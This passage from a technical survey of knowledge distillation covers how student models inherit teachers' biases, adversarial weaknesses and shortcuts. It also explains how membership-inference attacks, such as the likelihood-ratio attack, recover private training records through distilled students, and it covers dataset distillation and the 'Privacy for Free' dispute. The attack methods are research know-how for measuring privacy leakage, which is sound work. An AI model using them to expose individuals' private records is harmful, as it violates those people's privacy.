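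- **Unfamiliar backgrounds.** The teacher learned digits on plain, colored and photographic backgrounds, and the students only on plain ones. Distillation raised accuracy from 72.9% to 91.8% on colored backgrounds and from 56.1% to 67.9% on photographic ones.

These effects are easy to miss on ordinary test images. For one teacher-student pair, distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher from 75.6% to 77.2% on ordinary photographs and from 12.8% to about 31% on silhouettes.

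A student can learn to ignore color without seeing a recolored image for the same reason that it can learn a digit missing from its transfer set. In the linear case, matching the teacher's logits on enough varied images recovers all the teacher's weights, including a weight of zero on color. But if color and shape were perfectly correlated in the transfer set, many other weights would fit, and the student could rely on color while matching the teacher perfectly on those images.

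### Assumptions built into an architecture

An architecture's inductive bias is its tendency, before training, to favor some solutions over others. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it responds to a stroke in much the same way wherever the stroke appears. A fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel, so it must learn to recognize the stroke at each position separately.

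Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether a student can pick up this tendency from its teacher's outputs alone. They trained both kinds of network on ordinary handwritten digits and tested them on resized and shifted ones. The distilled students were trained only to match the teacher's probabilities, at temperature 5. The table gives averages over four runs.

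| Network | Ordinary digits | Resized | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, hard labels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Fully connected, hard labels | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Fully connected, fully connected teacher | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| Fully connected, convolutional teacher | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |

The convolutional teacher closed about two-thirds of the gap on resized digits but less than a quarter on shifted ones. Distillation from a fully connected teacher also helped a little, so part of the gain did not come from convolution. The result on shifted digits was probably weak because the training digits sit near the center of the image, so the teacher's outputs contain almost no information about how the student should handle strokes near the edge.

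Convolutional teachers also help vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), a transformer learned from the true labels and a teacher's top predictions, not its probabilities. A convolutional teacher with 80.0% accuracy produced a student with 82.7%, while a transformer teacher with 81.8% produced one with 81.9%.

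Distillation from a larger convolutional network reduced disagreement between student and teacher from 13.3% to 10.2% of images. The student's error rate also fell, from 18.2% to 16.6%, which would by itself reduce disagreement somewhat. *Co-advise* (2021) describes such students as copying the convolutional network's errors, and concludes that a teacher's inductive bias matters much more than its accuracy.

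Transfer in the other direction was weak. Ojha and colleagues distilled a vision transformer that based about 62% of its decisions on shape into a ResNet-18, but the student's share stayed at about 20%.

### Weakness and resistance to crafted images

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Ojha and colleagues altered 5,000 images using full access to the teacher's weights, then tested students on the ones that fooled the teacher.

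| Teacher and student | Images crafted against | Independent student fooled | Distilled student fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | Teacher | 44.2% | 52.0% |
| VGG-19 to VGG-11 | Teacher | 62.3% | 69.7% |
| VGG-19 to VGG-11 | An unrelated ResNet-18 | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer to ResNet-18 | Teacher | 21.9% | 21.6% |

VGG-19 and VGG-11 are both convolutional networks. The third row shows that distillation did not make the student much weaker in general, so it had inherited some of its own teacher's weaknesses. Distilled students that were no more accurate than independent ones also inherited weaknesses from their teachers. The students had no access to the teacher's weights and never trained on an altered image.

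Students can inherit resistance to adversarial attacks in the same way. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) started with a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples, which classified 44.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. They distilled it using only unaltered images. Under attack, a student with the same architecture scored 40.1% and a smaller MobileNetV2 scored 38.2%, while students of an ordinary teacher scored zero.

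But this result does not always hold. A larger teacher scored 45.8% under attack, but its MobileNetV2 student scored 5.5%. On unaltered images, the student scored 92.5% and the teacher 84.4%, so the student had clearly learned a different function. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) concludes that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes such failures to robust features that the teacher uses and a smaller student cannot represent. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) finds that robustness transfers more readily when images crafted to fool the student also fool the teacher. Goldblum and colleagues got better results by including attacks in the training. They trained a MobileNetV2 student to give the same answers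 on altered images as its ResNet-18 teacher gave on the unaltered ones. The student scored 50.2% under attack, higher than its teacher.

### Shortcuts that the transfer set conceals

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. If most photographs of waterbirds show water, a classifier can do well by relying on the background. A teacher that relies on the bird and a student that relies on the water can then give the same outputs on most of the transfer set.

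Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, tested this with a teacher they had guided to rely on the bird. They distilled it on photographs whose backgrounds matched the class, then tested the students with the backgrounds reversed. Students that also learned to match the teacher's heat maps were significantly more accurate than students that matched only its outputs. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) planted artificial shortcuts in images and found that the accuracy of simple distillation methods fell almost to the level of random guessing, while a method that aligned student and teacher more closely remained robust.

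Training a teacher to avoid shortcuts does not guarantee that its students will avoid them. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested eight methods of reducing reliance on shortcuts in text and image classifiers. On average, students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary test data and 7.3 points below on examples where the shortcut fails. Larger teachers did not reliably help. Better training data reduced the 7.3-point gap to 5.4 points. Distilling through a series of models of intermediate size reduced it to 5.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it to 6.5.

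A teacher's shortcut can also affect a student that has no access to the feature behind it. In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), a study of network traffic rather than images, the teacher's training data contained a planted feature that gave away the class, and the student's data did not. The student was as accurate as one whose teacher had no shortcut, but its calibration error was 0.0086 higher because it had inherited the teacher's overconfidence. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, analyze the digit experiment, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from auxiliary logits, extra outputs that stand for no class, even though its targets don't include the class probabilities.

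## Leakage of the teacher's private training data

A student can inherit behaviors that do not appear in its training images. It can also inherit traces of individual records from the teacher's training data, which matters when those records are medical files or private messages. Some researchers had proposed distillation as a way to keep such records private.

### Distillation as a privacy measure

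Suppose a hospital trains a teacher on its patients' records and keeps the teacher secret. It then uses the teacher to label public records and releases a student trained only on those. The student was never trained on the hospital's patients' records, so it should reveal little about those patients.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2019), in *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*, built a defense on this idea alone, using a student with the same architecture as the teacher. According to the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), the method keeps only the public inputs on which the teacher is confident, because the teacher's answers on these easy inputs should depend little on any particular private record. Chourasia, Enkhtaivan and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy*, point out that the method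 needs a large amount of public data, which may not exist in medicine or finance. Researchers have made similar privacy claims for small artificial training sets.

These methods rely on intuition. The teacher answers public inputs using weights trained on the private records, and a single record can change those weights considerably.

### Votes, noise and a provable limit

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, added the missing guarantee with a method called PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. It has four steps:

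1. Split the private data into many parts that do not overlap, and train one teacher on each part.
2. Show all the teachers a public input, and count how many vote for each class.
3. Add random noise to each count, and release only the class with the highest noisy count.
4. Train the student on a small number of these labels, together with unlabeled public data.

If $n_j(x)$ is the number of teachers that vote for class $j$ on input $x$, the released label is

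$$f(x) = \arg\max_j \big\{\, n_j(x) + \mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma) \,\big\}$$

where $\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)$ is random noise with a typical size of $1/\gamma$. A smaller $\gamma$ means more noise and more privacy.

Each private record is used to train only one teacher, so changing it can move at most one vote. Suppose 200 of 250 teachers label a digit as a 3 and 30 label it as an 8. Without one of the records, the counts might be 199 and 31. Papernot and colleagues added noise with a typical size of 20, which hides a shift of one vote but almost never overturns a lead of 170.

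The guarantee takes the form of differential privacy. Write $P_d(S)$ for the probability that training on a dataset $d$ gives one of the results in a set $S$. The training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such set and every pair of datasets $d$ and $d'$ that are one example apart,

$$P_d(S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P_{d'}(S) + \delta$$

Anything an outsider might observe is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as probable with a given record as without it, apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$. One noisy label has an $\varepsilon$ of at most $2\gamma$, or 0.1 here, which is a factor of about 1.1. The privacy loss grows with every label, so the student for handwritten digits received only 100. A standard formula gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 5.80 for those 100 labels. Papernot and colleagues reduced this to 2.04 by showing that a label adds very little privacy loss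 when nearly all the teachers agree.

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) switched to noise that produces extreme values less often, and gave the student no label when the teachers disagreed. Labels given despite disagreement weaken the privacy guarantee the most and are also the most likely to be wrong.

| Task | Version | $\varepsilon$ | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
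|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2016 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 2018 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 2016 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | 2018 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| 150 printed symbols | 2018 | 0.84 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 8.19 allows a factor of about 3,600, which is a weak guarantee, although the real leak may be far smaller than the bound. PATE also withholds dark knowledge from the student to get its guarantee. The student learns which class won the vote, but not which class came second or by how much, which an ordinary teacher's soft targets would show.

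### How membership inference works

Without a proof that a model does not leak its training data, researchers test for leaks by attacking it. In membership inference, the attacker already has an example and tries to determine whether the model trained on it. If all the training records came from people with a certain disease, an attacker who confirms that someone's record was among them learns that the person has the disease.

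The simplest way to test whether a model trained on an example is to check whether its loss on that example is low, since training lowers the loss on the examples it uses. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be training examples, it was right only 48% of the time, because easy images have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

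Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack, instead asks how this example behaves in models that did and did not train on it:

1. Train many models of the same kind on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the example and half do not. These are called shadow models.
2. Record the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the example's correct label, and convert it to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which makes the values roughly follow a bell curve.
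3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the example and another to those that did not.
4. Compute $\phi$ for the model under attack, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\; \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\; \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

If models trained on the example average 6, models trained without it average 2, both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacked model gives 5, then $\Lambda$ is $e^{4}$, or about 55, so the attacked model very probably trained on the example.

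Carlini and colleagues also argue that attacks should be judged by how many members they find while producing very few false positives (non-members labelled as members), rather than by average accuracy. An attack that is certain about one person in a thousand and guesses about the rest is right 50.05% of the time, but so is a useless attack that does very slightly better than guessing on everyone. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4% of the members of a CIFAR-10 training set, and the simple loss attack found none. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes the likelihood-ratio attack as widely regarded as the best of its kind at such low false-positive rates.

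Many papers instead report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

### Attacking the teacher's data through the student

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, used this attack to test whether distillation protects the teacher's training data. They removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and divided the remaining images into 30,000 for the teacher and 14,725 for the student. The student trained on its own images, labeled only with the teacher's soft targets. For their strongest attack, they repeated the procedure many times, training shadow teachers with and without each image and distilling a shadow student from each teacher.

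The student learns about the private images only through the teacher, so it cannot reveal more about them than the teacher does. Jagielski and colleagues found that distillation made the attack less accurate on average but left a large fraction of the teacher's images nearly as exposed as before. For the least protected 5% of examples, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by less than 5 and 4 points on two tabular datasets. Distillation protected the other examples more, some of them much more. Examples that were easy to identify through the teacher also tended to be easy to identify through the student.

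Leakage was worse when the teacher's and student's datasets were similar. When Jagielski and colleagues put the near-duplicates back, teacher images with a near-copy in the student's set became significantly more exposed. An attacker could also make other private images easier to identify, before and after distillation, by adding mislabeled images to the teacher's data.

Distillation also does little to protect the student's own transfer set. Even an attacker who had to train a substitute for the teacher could identify about 1% of the student's training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate of guessing. The leakage can be very strong for language models. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 for identifying which of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts a student had trained on.

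### A parrot in the outputs for other images

The student was not trained on the private images, so information about them must have reached it through the soft targets for its own images. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with an attack that used only the teacher's outputs on the student's images and never queried any model on the private images.

One private image was a photograph of a red parrot, labeled "bird". For each of the student's images, the researchers compared the average "bird" logit from shadow teachers that had trained on the parrot with the average from those that had not. They kept the ten images on which the two averages differed most, computed a likelihood ratio for each and multiplied the ten ratios together. They used the product to infer, with 73% accuracy, whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training data.

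Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others belonged to different classes but had similar red colors. Training on the parrot had led the teacher to associate red slightly with birds, which raised the probability of "bird" for other red things. The teacher's output for a student image can therefore depend on whether one particular photograph was in the private data, even if the student image is correctly labeled, contains no bird and resembles the parrot only in color.

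The missing 3 in the digit experiment is a larger case of the same effect. In that experiment, the small probabilities for other digits carried information about a whole class, while here they carry information about a single example, much as a memorizing teacher's soft targets revealed random labels that its student had never seen. The attack relied on the logit for the parrot's class. When Jagielski and colleagues instead used the logit for each student image's own label and did not pick out the informative images, the attack did no better than chance.

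The ten images were "unrelated" to the parrot only in a limited sense, since they shared visible features with it. Finding them took thousands of shadow models and a copy of the parrot photograph. The parrot was also a favorable case. Across the CIFAR-10 images, the attack found only about one member in 1,000 at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, which is ten times the rate of guessing.

Attacking the trained student worked better than reading the soft targets, even though the student learned only from those targets. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training interpolates between the targets, so many targets that each contain a weak trace of the parrot combine into one prediction for the parrot itself. The attacker can get that prediction by querying the student.

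### Membership signals in language models

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, ran the same kind of test on language models. They fine-tuned teachers on 5,500 instructions with answers, then distilled them using 5,500 others from the same collection, checking that the two sets did not overlap. None of the six distillation methods they tried stopped all seven attacks.

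The best attacks on students reached an AUC of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation method, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for the best attacks on the teachers. Students leaked the most when they wrote their own answers and learned the teacher's probabilities for them, though they leaked less with a different loss. Smaller students also leaked less, but they were worse at the task.

The risk to any one record is lower than an AUC of 0.83 suggests. On students from the OPT model family, attacks that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members identified only about 1.8% of members, averaged over methods and attacks. The best attack on their teacher identified 69%. Distillation evidently weakened the signal a great deal at this low false-positive rate but did not remove it.

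On-policy distillation, which also trains the student on its own answers, raises a further risk when the teacher sees material that the student does not. For example, the teacher might see a doctor's confidential notes on a case while the student sees only the case description. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, asked whether the student reveals which records the teacher used in this way during distillation, as opposed to records from the teacher's own earlier training.

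The obvious attack, which uses the student's loss on the reference answer, failed because only the teacher had seen that answer and the student had never trained to produce it. Its AUC was 0.516 in one mathematics experiment. Lu and colleagues instead had the student write eight new answers for each record and scored every token by how far its log-probability exceeded the highest value from eight reference models trained without the record. Only about 7% of tokens were more likely under the student than under every reference model, but those tokens provided most of the signal, so the attack counts them in full and gives the others a small weight.

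Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, the new attack had an average AUC of 0.875. The best earlier attack on each student averaged 0.614, or 0.826 when given the same newly written answers, so most of the improvement came from using what the student writes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new attack found between 21% and 74% of members. Its AUC was still between 0.66 and 0.85 when the attacker could see only text and no probabilities.

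The attacker in these tests knew a lot, including the student's starting model, the teacher and the training settings. Other tests need even more information. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that measures how much closer distillation brought a student to its teacher, which requires the student's full probabilities from before and after training.

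Differentially private training stopped the attack of Lu and colleagues but also removed most of the accuracy gain from distillation. With a nominal $\varepsilon$ of about 8, the attack's AUC on the medical student model fell from 0.97 to 0.50. An $\varepsilon$ of 8 is a weak formal guarantee, but it was enough to reduce this particular attack to guessing. Distillation then improved the medical student's accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points instead of 3.98, while the mathematics student kept a third of its gain.

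### Word-for-word recall

Another way to measure leakage is to give a model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest. By this measure, distillation appears to reduce leakage. The table below shows the rates for three model families on Borkar and colleagues' million passages of web text. The models in the middle row are the same size as the students and were trained on the same passages without a teacher.

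| Share of passages recalled | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |
| Model of the student's size, no teacher | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| Distilled student | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

Borkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the targets. Ordinary training rewards a small model for giving high probability to the exact next token, even in passages it can only predict by memorizing them. Soft targets let it spread probability over several tokens instead. The Pythia student memorized 706 passages, and the teacher and the model trained without a teacher had both memorized 96% of them. They were mostly repetitive, easily compressed text. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages and distilled again, the new student memorized four passages.

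The student that picked up only 18 of the 1,955 passages memorized by the teacher alone was trained on soft targets. Borkar and colleagues also trained a student on text the teacher wrote when given the first 50 tokens of each passage. This student's overall memorization rate was again 0.07%, but it memorized 50 of the teacher-only passages, nearly three times as many. If the teacher has memorized a passage, its continuation is the passage itself, and every token serves as a hard label. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why, in their experiments, students trained on a teacher's text were the easiest to attack at low false-positive rates.

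*From Teacher to Student* (Singh, 2025) distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 760 million, using a single instruction dataset. The smaller model reproduced 52% of sampled training answers after ordinary fine-tuning, 47% after distillation with soft targets, 32% after training on the teacher's text, and only 9% after distillation with the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. This loss penalizes the student for giving probability to answers the teacher considers unlikely. Zhang and colleagues found that it also weakened membership attacks.

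### Why the measures disagree

The findings disagree partly because the experiments had different designs. Borkar and colleagues, like Singh, trained the students on the sensitive text itself, so their results only compare distillation with ordinary training. Jagielski and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues instead tested the hospital's plan, in which the student never sees the private data.

Recall tests and attacks that use reference models also measure different things. Suppose training raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.3 at each of 50 positions in a passage, while some wrong token always has probability 0.4. A model that picks the most probable token will never produce a right one, so a recall test finds nothing. Yet the whole passage has become $1.5^{50}$ times as probable, a factor of more than 600 million. An attacker who knows from reference models that the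 usual probability is 0.2 will easily detect the increase.

A model can also reproduce text without revealing whether it trained on it. Zhang and colleagues found that membership in the training data was easiest to detect in creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, with AUCs close to 0.90. The AUC was below 0.60 for classification and for questions about a supplied passage, even though word-for-word recall was highest on these tasks. This is probably because the answers are short or appear in the prompt, so a capable model gets them right whether or not it trained on them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) likewise concludes that reproducing part of a text is not a reliable sign that a model trained on it. A low recall rate therefore suggests that a model copies little, but it is weak evidence that the training data is private.

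The same distinction may explain the conflicting results on temperature. Borkar and colleagues' students recalled less at higher temperatures, but Jagielski and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 made their image students slightly safer, cutting the number of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% by a factor of about four. A high temperature makes an exact match less likely but gives the student more information about the teacher's smaller logits, where the parrot left its trace. The two studies used different kinds of data and models, which may also contribute to the difference.

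Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had reported that high temperatures reduce membership leakage in image models as well. Jagielski and colleagues suspect this happened because temperatures as high as 10 made the students less accurate, so they learned less of everything from the teacher, including private information.

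## Distilled datasets with no recognizable content

A teacher's dark knowledge is a by-product of its training. A digit classifier's outputs on 2s contain information about what a 3 looks like, although nobody trained it to provide that information. Dataset distillation instead deliberately adjusts a few artificial training examples until training on them produces a chosen result. The finished examples often look like static, yet a network can learn to read digits from ten of them.

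### Optimizing the data instead of the network

Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the network's weights. *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) instead adjusts the training images, using two nested steps.

In the inner step, a network with starting weights $\theta_0$ trains on the synthetic images $\tilde{x}$ for one step of size $\tilde{\eta}$:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \tilde{\eta}\, \nabla_{\theta_0} \ell(\tilde{x}, \theta_0)$$

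The outer step measures the loss of the resulting network on the real data $x$, and changes the synthetic images and the step size to lower it:

$$\min_{\tilde{x},\, \tilde{\eta}} \; \ell\big(x,\; \theta_0 - \tilde{\eta}\, \nabla_{\theta_0} \ell(\tilde{x}, \theta_0)\big)$$

The new weights are a differentiable function of the pixels, so calculus gives the effect of each pixel on the final loss. The method repeats the two steps many times, slightly adjusting every pixel each time. It can also trace the loss back through several inner steps.

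Wang and colleagues compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST into ten, one per digit. A small convolutional network recognized 12.90% of test digits before training on the ten images and 93.76% afterwards. Training on the full set gives about 99%.

### Known and random starting weights

The 93.76% applies only to a network that starts from the exact weights used in the optimization. Wang and colleagues also optimized images for random starting weights and tested them on 200 new networks. The table compares the two cases with 100 images each.

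| Task | Distilled images, known start | Distilled images, random start | Random real images | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.6% | 79.5% | 68.6% | About 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.0% | 36.8% | 21.3% | About 80% |

Accuracy was 17 points lower on both tasks when the network's starting weights were not known. For digits, the random-start result varied by about 8 points between networks, and plain averages of the real images in each class reached 77.1%, so the optimization had gained little. Much of the known-start images' effectiveness therefore came from information about one particular network. The images' appearance is consistent with this, since the known-start images look like noise, while many of the random-start images show recognizable features of their class, such as the outline of a ship.

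A model with two weights shows why the starting weights matter so much. Suppose the best weights are (3, 4), and the model starts at (0, 0) and trains on half the squared error with a step size of 1. One synthetic example, with features (3, 4) and target 1, is enough to reach the best weights. The model predicts 0, so the error is −1 and the step moves the weights by (3, 4). But a model that starts at (1, 0) predicts 3 for the same example, so its error is 2 and it moves by −2 times (3, 4), to (−5, −8). The example leads to the best weights in one step only from (0, 0). Two examples, (1, 0) with target 3 and (0, 1) with target 4, lead there in one step from any starting weights if the model sums their losses.

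Wang and colleagues proved that, for linear regression, a synthetic dataset needs at least as many examples as the model has weights if one training step on it is to reach the best solution from any starting weights. For images, that means thousands of examples. Ten or a hundred images can work only when the possible starting networks respond to them in similar ways.

Results for pretrained networks also depend on whether the weights are known. A classifier of house numbers adapted to handwritten digits with 100 distilled images reached 96.2% accuracy when its weights were known and 85.2% when they were not, about the same as with 100 real digits (84.6%). With known weights, one distilled image per species taught a pretrained network to identify 38.8% of birds from 200 species, compared with 41.2% after training on the full dataset and 7.1% after training on one real photograph per species.

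### Matching gradients, trajectories or features

Tracing the loss back through a long training run takes a lot of memory and time. Later methods replace it with a simpler target:

- **Gradient matching** makes the synthetic images produce nearly the same training gradient as the real ones, at many points during training and from many random starts.
- **Trajectory matching**, introduced in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022), first records how a network's weights change as it trains on the real data. It then starts a new network at a random point on that path, trains it briefly on the synthetic images and adjusts the images so that it ends near a later point on the path.
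- **Distribution matching** gives the synthetic images the same average internal features as the real ones, measured in randomly initialized networks.

The best results now come close to those of ordinary training, but with much larger synthetic sets. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trajectory-matching method reached 85.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 synthetic images, compared with 84.8% for the 50,000 real ones.

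### Fewer examples than classes

In Wang and colleagues' method, each image had a hard label. Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2019), in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*, optimized the labels along with the pixels. When the network started from known weights, training on ten distilled digit images gave 96.13% accuracy, and training on five, fewer than one per digit, gave 91.56%.

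Some of the learned labels look like a teacher's dark knowledge. For the image that mainly represented 9, the second-highest score was for 4, which resembles a 9. But the label for the 4 image had equal scores for 3 and 9, and a 4 hardly resembles a 3. The optimization keeps whatever scores help the network, whether or not they reflect a resemblance.

Sucholutsky and Schonlau later worked out how a class can exist without an example of its own. In *'Less Than One'-Shot Learning* (2020), they used a simple classifier that adds up the labels of the two training points, each divided by its distance from the new point, and picks the class with the highest total. Put the two points 3 units apart and give them these labels:

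$$y_1 = \left(\tfrac{3}{5}, \tfrac{2}{5}, 0\right), \qquad y_2 = \left(0, \tfrac{2}{5}, \tfrac{3}{5}\right)$$

Halfway between the two points, both distances are 1.5, and the totals for the three classes are 0.40, 0.53 and 0.40. The second class has the highest total, although neither point ranks it first. It stays highest from 1 to 2 units along the line between the points. Two points with suitable labels can provably separate any finite number of classes this way. Similarly, the missing 3 in the digit experiment appears in the training data only as a runner-up.

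### How much the labels explain

Most methods that work on large datasets take their soft labels from a trained network, so the labels, rather than the strange images, may be responsible for the results. Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, tested this by skipping the image optimization and labeling random real photographs from ImageNet with a trained network's probabilities.

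The comparison method was SRe²L, which synthesizes images to fit a pretrained network and then uses that network to label 300 distorted versions of each. All the students in the table are ResNet-18s.

| Images per class | Random photographs, hard labels | Random photographs, one soft label each | Random photographs, SRe²L-style labels | SRe²L's synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
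| 10 | 3.9% | 23.9% | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| 50 | 20.4% | 47.9% | 54.3% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 28.2% | 53.4% | 54.7% | 52.8% |
| 200 | 37.8% | 56.8% | 57.7% | 57.0% |

With ten or more images per class, random photographs with the same kind of labels did at least as well as the synthetic images. The 300 labels for each image, each covering 1,000 classes, contain 300,000 numbers, about twice as many as the pixel values in an ordinary ImageNet input. So at this scale, the gain came mostly from knowledge distillation and from dark knowledge that the labeling network had acquired in ordinary training.

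The title overstates its case when the dataset is small, because optimized pixels then clearly contain something useful. With one image per class on CIFAR-10, the best optimized images gave 53.2% accuracy, and random photographs with soft labels gave 21.1%. With 50 images per class, the figures were 75.3% and 62.1%.

Later evaluations of large datasets agree with Qin and colleagues. *DD-Ranking* (2025) attributes the accuracy gains of recent methods mainly to soft labels. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of images hardly matters once soft labels are plentiful. With hard labels, only one of the tested methods reliably beat random photographs on ImageNet.

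Qin and colleagues also tested removing information selectively on TinyImageNet. When they removed every image of one class but kept its probabilities in the labels of other images, accuracy on that class fell only a little. When they kept the images but set the class's probability to zero in the other labels, a student trained on one image per class got none of that class right. These results agree with the random-data experiments of Behrens and Zdeborová, but the small drop for the class without images conflicts with the near-zero accuracy on missing classes that Ye and colleagues found with ordinary teachers. One likely reason is that Qin and colleagues generally chose teachers from early in training, when their answers still vary more within each class.

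Students trained on very small datasets learned most from an inaccurate teacher. With one image per class, the best labels came from a network that had made 11 passes through its training data. Its top guess for a picture of a German shepherd was "bison", with a probability of 2%. A network trained for longer identified the dog correctly, but students learned less from so few of its labels.

Qin and colleagues then optimized the labels directly, with the photographs fixed and no teacher. The resulting labels most resembled those from pass 13 of a teacher's training, close to the best stopping point. The researchers concluded that the optimization rediscovers a teacher's knowledge. The match is not exact, since with one image per class the optimized labels gave 13.5% accuracy and the single teacher's labels gave 7.6%.

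### The "Privacy for Free" dispute

Distilled images that resemble no real photograph seem like a safe way to share private data. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued in *Privacy for Free* that dataset distillation protects the original records without any extra steps. The paper won an award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

The researchers measured protection by the attack advantage, which is twice the amount by which a membership attack's accuracy exceeds 50%, so guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack 100%. The advantage was 92.8% for a network trained on a random 1% of the private CIFAR-10 images, and 1.06% (±1.2 percentage points) for one trained on the same number of synthetic images, made by distribution matching starting from noise. They also gave a proof that removing one of $n$ records changes the trained model by an amount on the order of $m/n$, where $m$ is the number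 of synthetic images.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, replied that the two attacks were tested differently. In the first test, the attacker had to tell the selected 1% from an equal number of private images that the network had never used. In the second, the attacker had to tell all the private images from images outside the private set. When the network was trained on a random 1%, the attack's advantage on the second test was only 1.6%, because the network had never used the other 99% of the private images. Throwing away 99% of the data thus protected it about as well as distilling it. Dong and colleagues had mentioned the change of setup. They had also found that synthetic images leak badly when the optimization starts from real photographs; the attack's advantage on those photographs was 64.2%.

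The distilled images also gave lower accuracy (59%) than differentially private training of the same network at $\varepsilon = 8$ (61%). Other published private methods reached 64% and 66% with the stronger guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2$.

The proof had two weaknesses. It covers networks that extract features linearly, and in that case distribution matching does no more than shift the starting images $s'_i$ so that their average equals that of the real images $x_j$:

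$$s_i = s'_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j$$

A shift like this cannot turn noise into useful training data, so the proof has little bearing on the method that works. The proof also assumes that training picks the final weights at random according to a formula that is itself a standard differentially private mechanism, so the privacy it establishes comes from that assumption.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr also tested a worst case, using two versions of CIFAR-10, one with a single image in a certain class and one with two. After distribution matching, an attacker could always tell which version the network came from. The case is contrived, but a differentially private method would have to hide the extra image even there.

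The newer attack by Chen and colleagues works because many synthetic sets encode how a network's weights changed during training. An outsider who has only the synthetic images can infer the type of network behind them, train a close copy, and use the copy to infer whether a given image was in the private data and to generate images like the private ones. They count an image as recovered if the original network assigns it to the intended class, even if no such photograph was in that data.

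### Synthetic text

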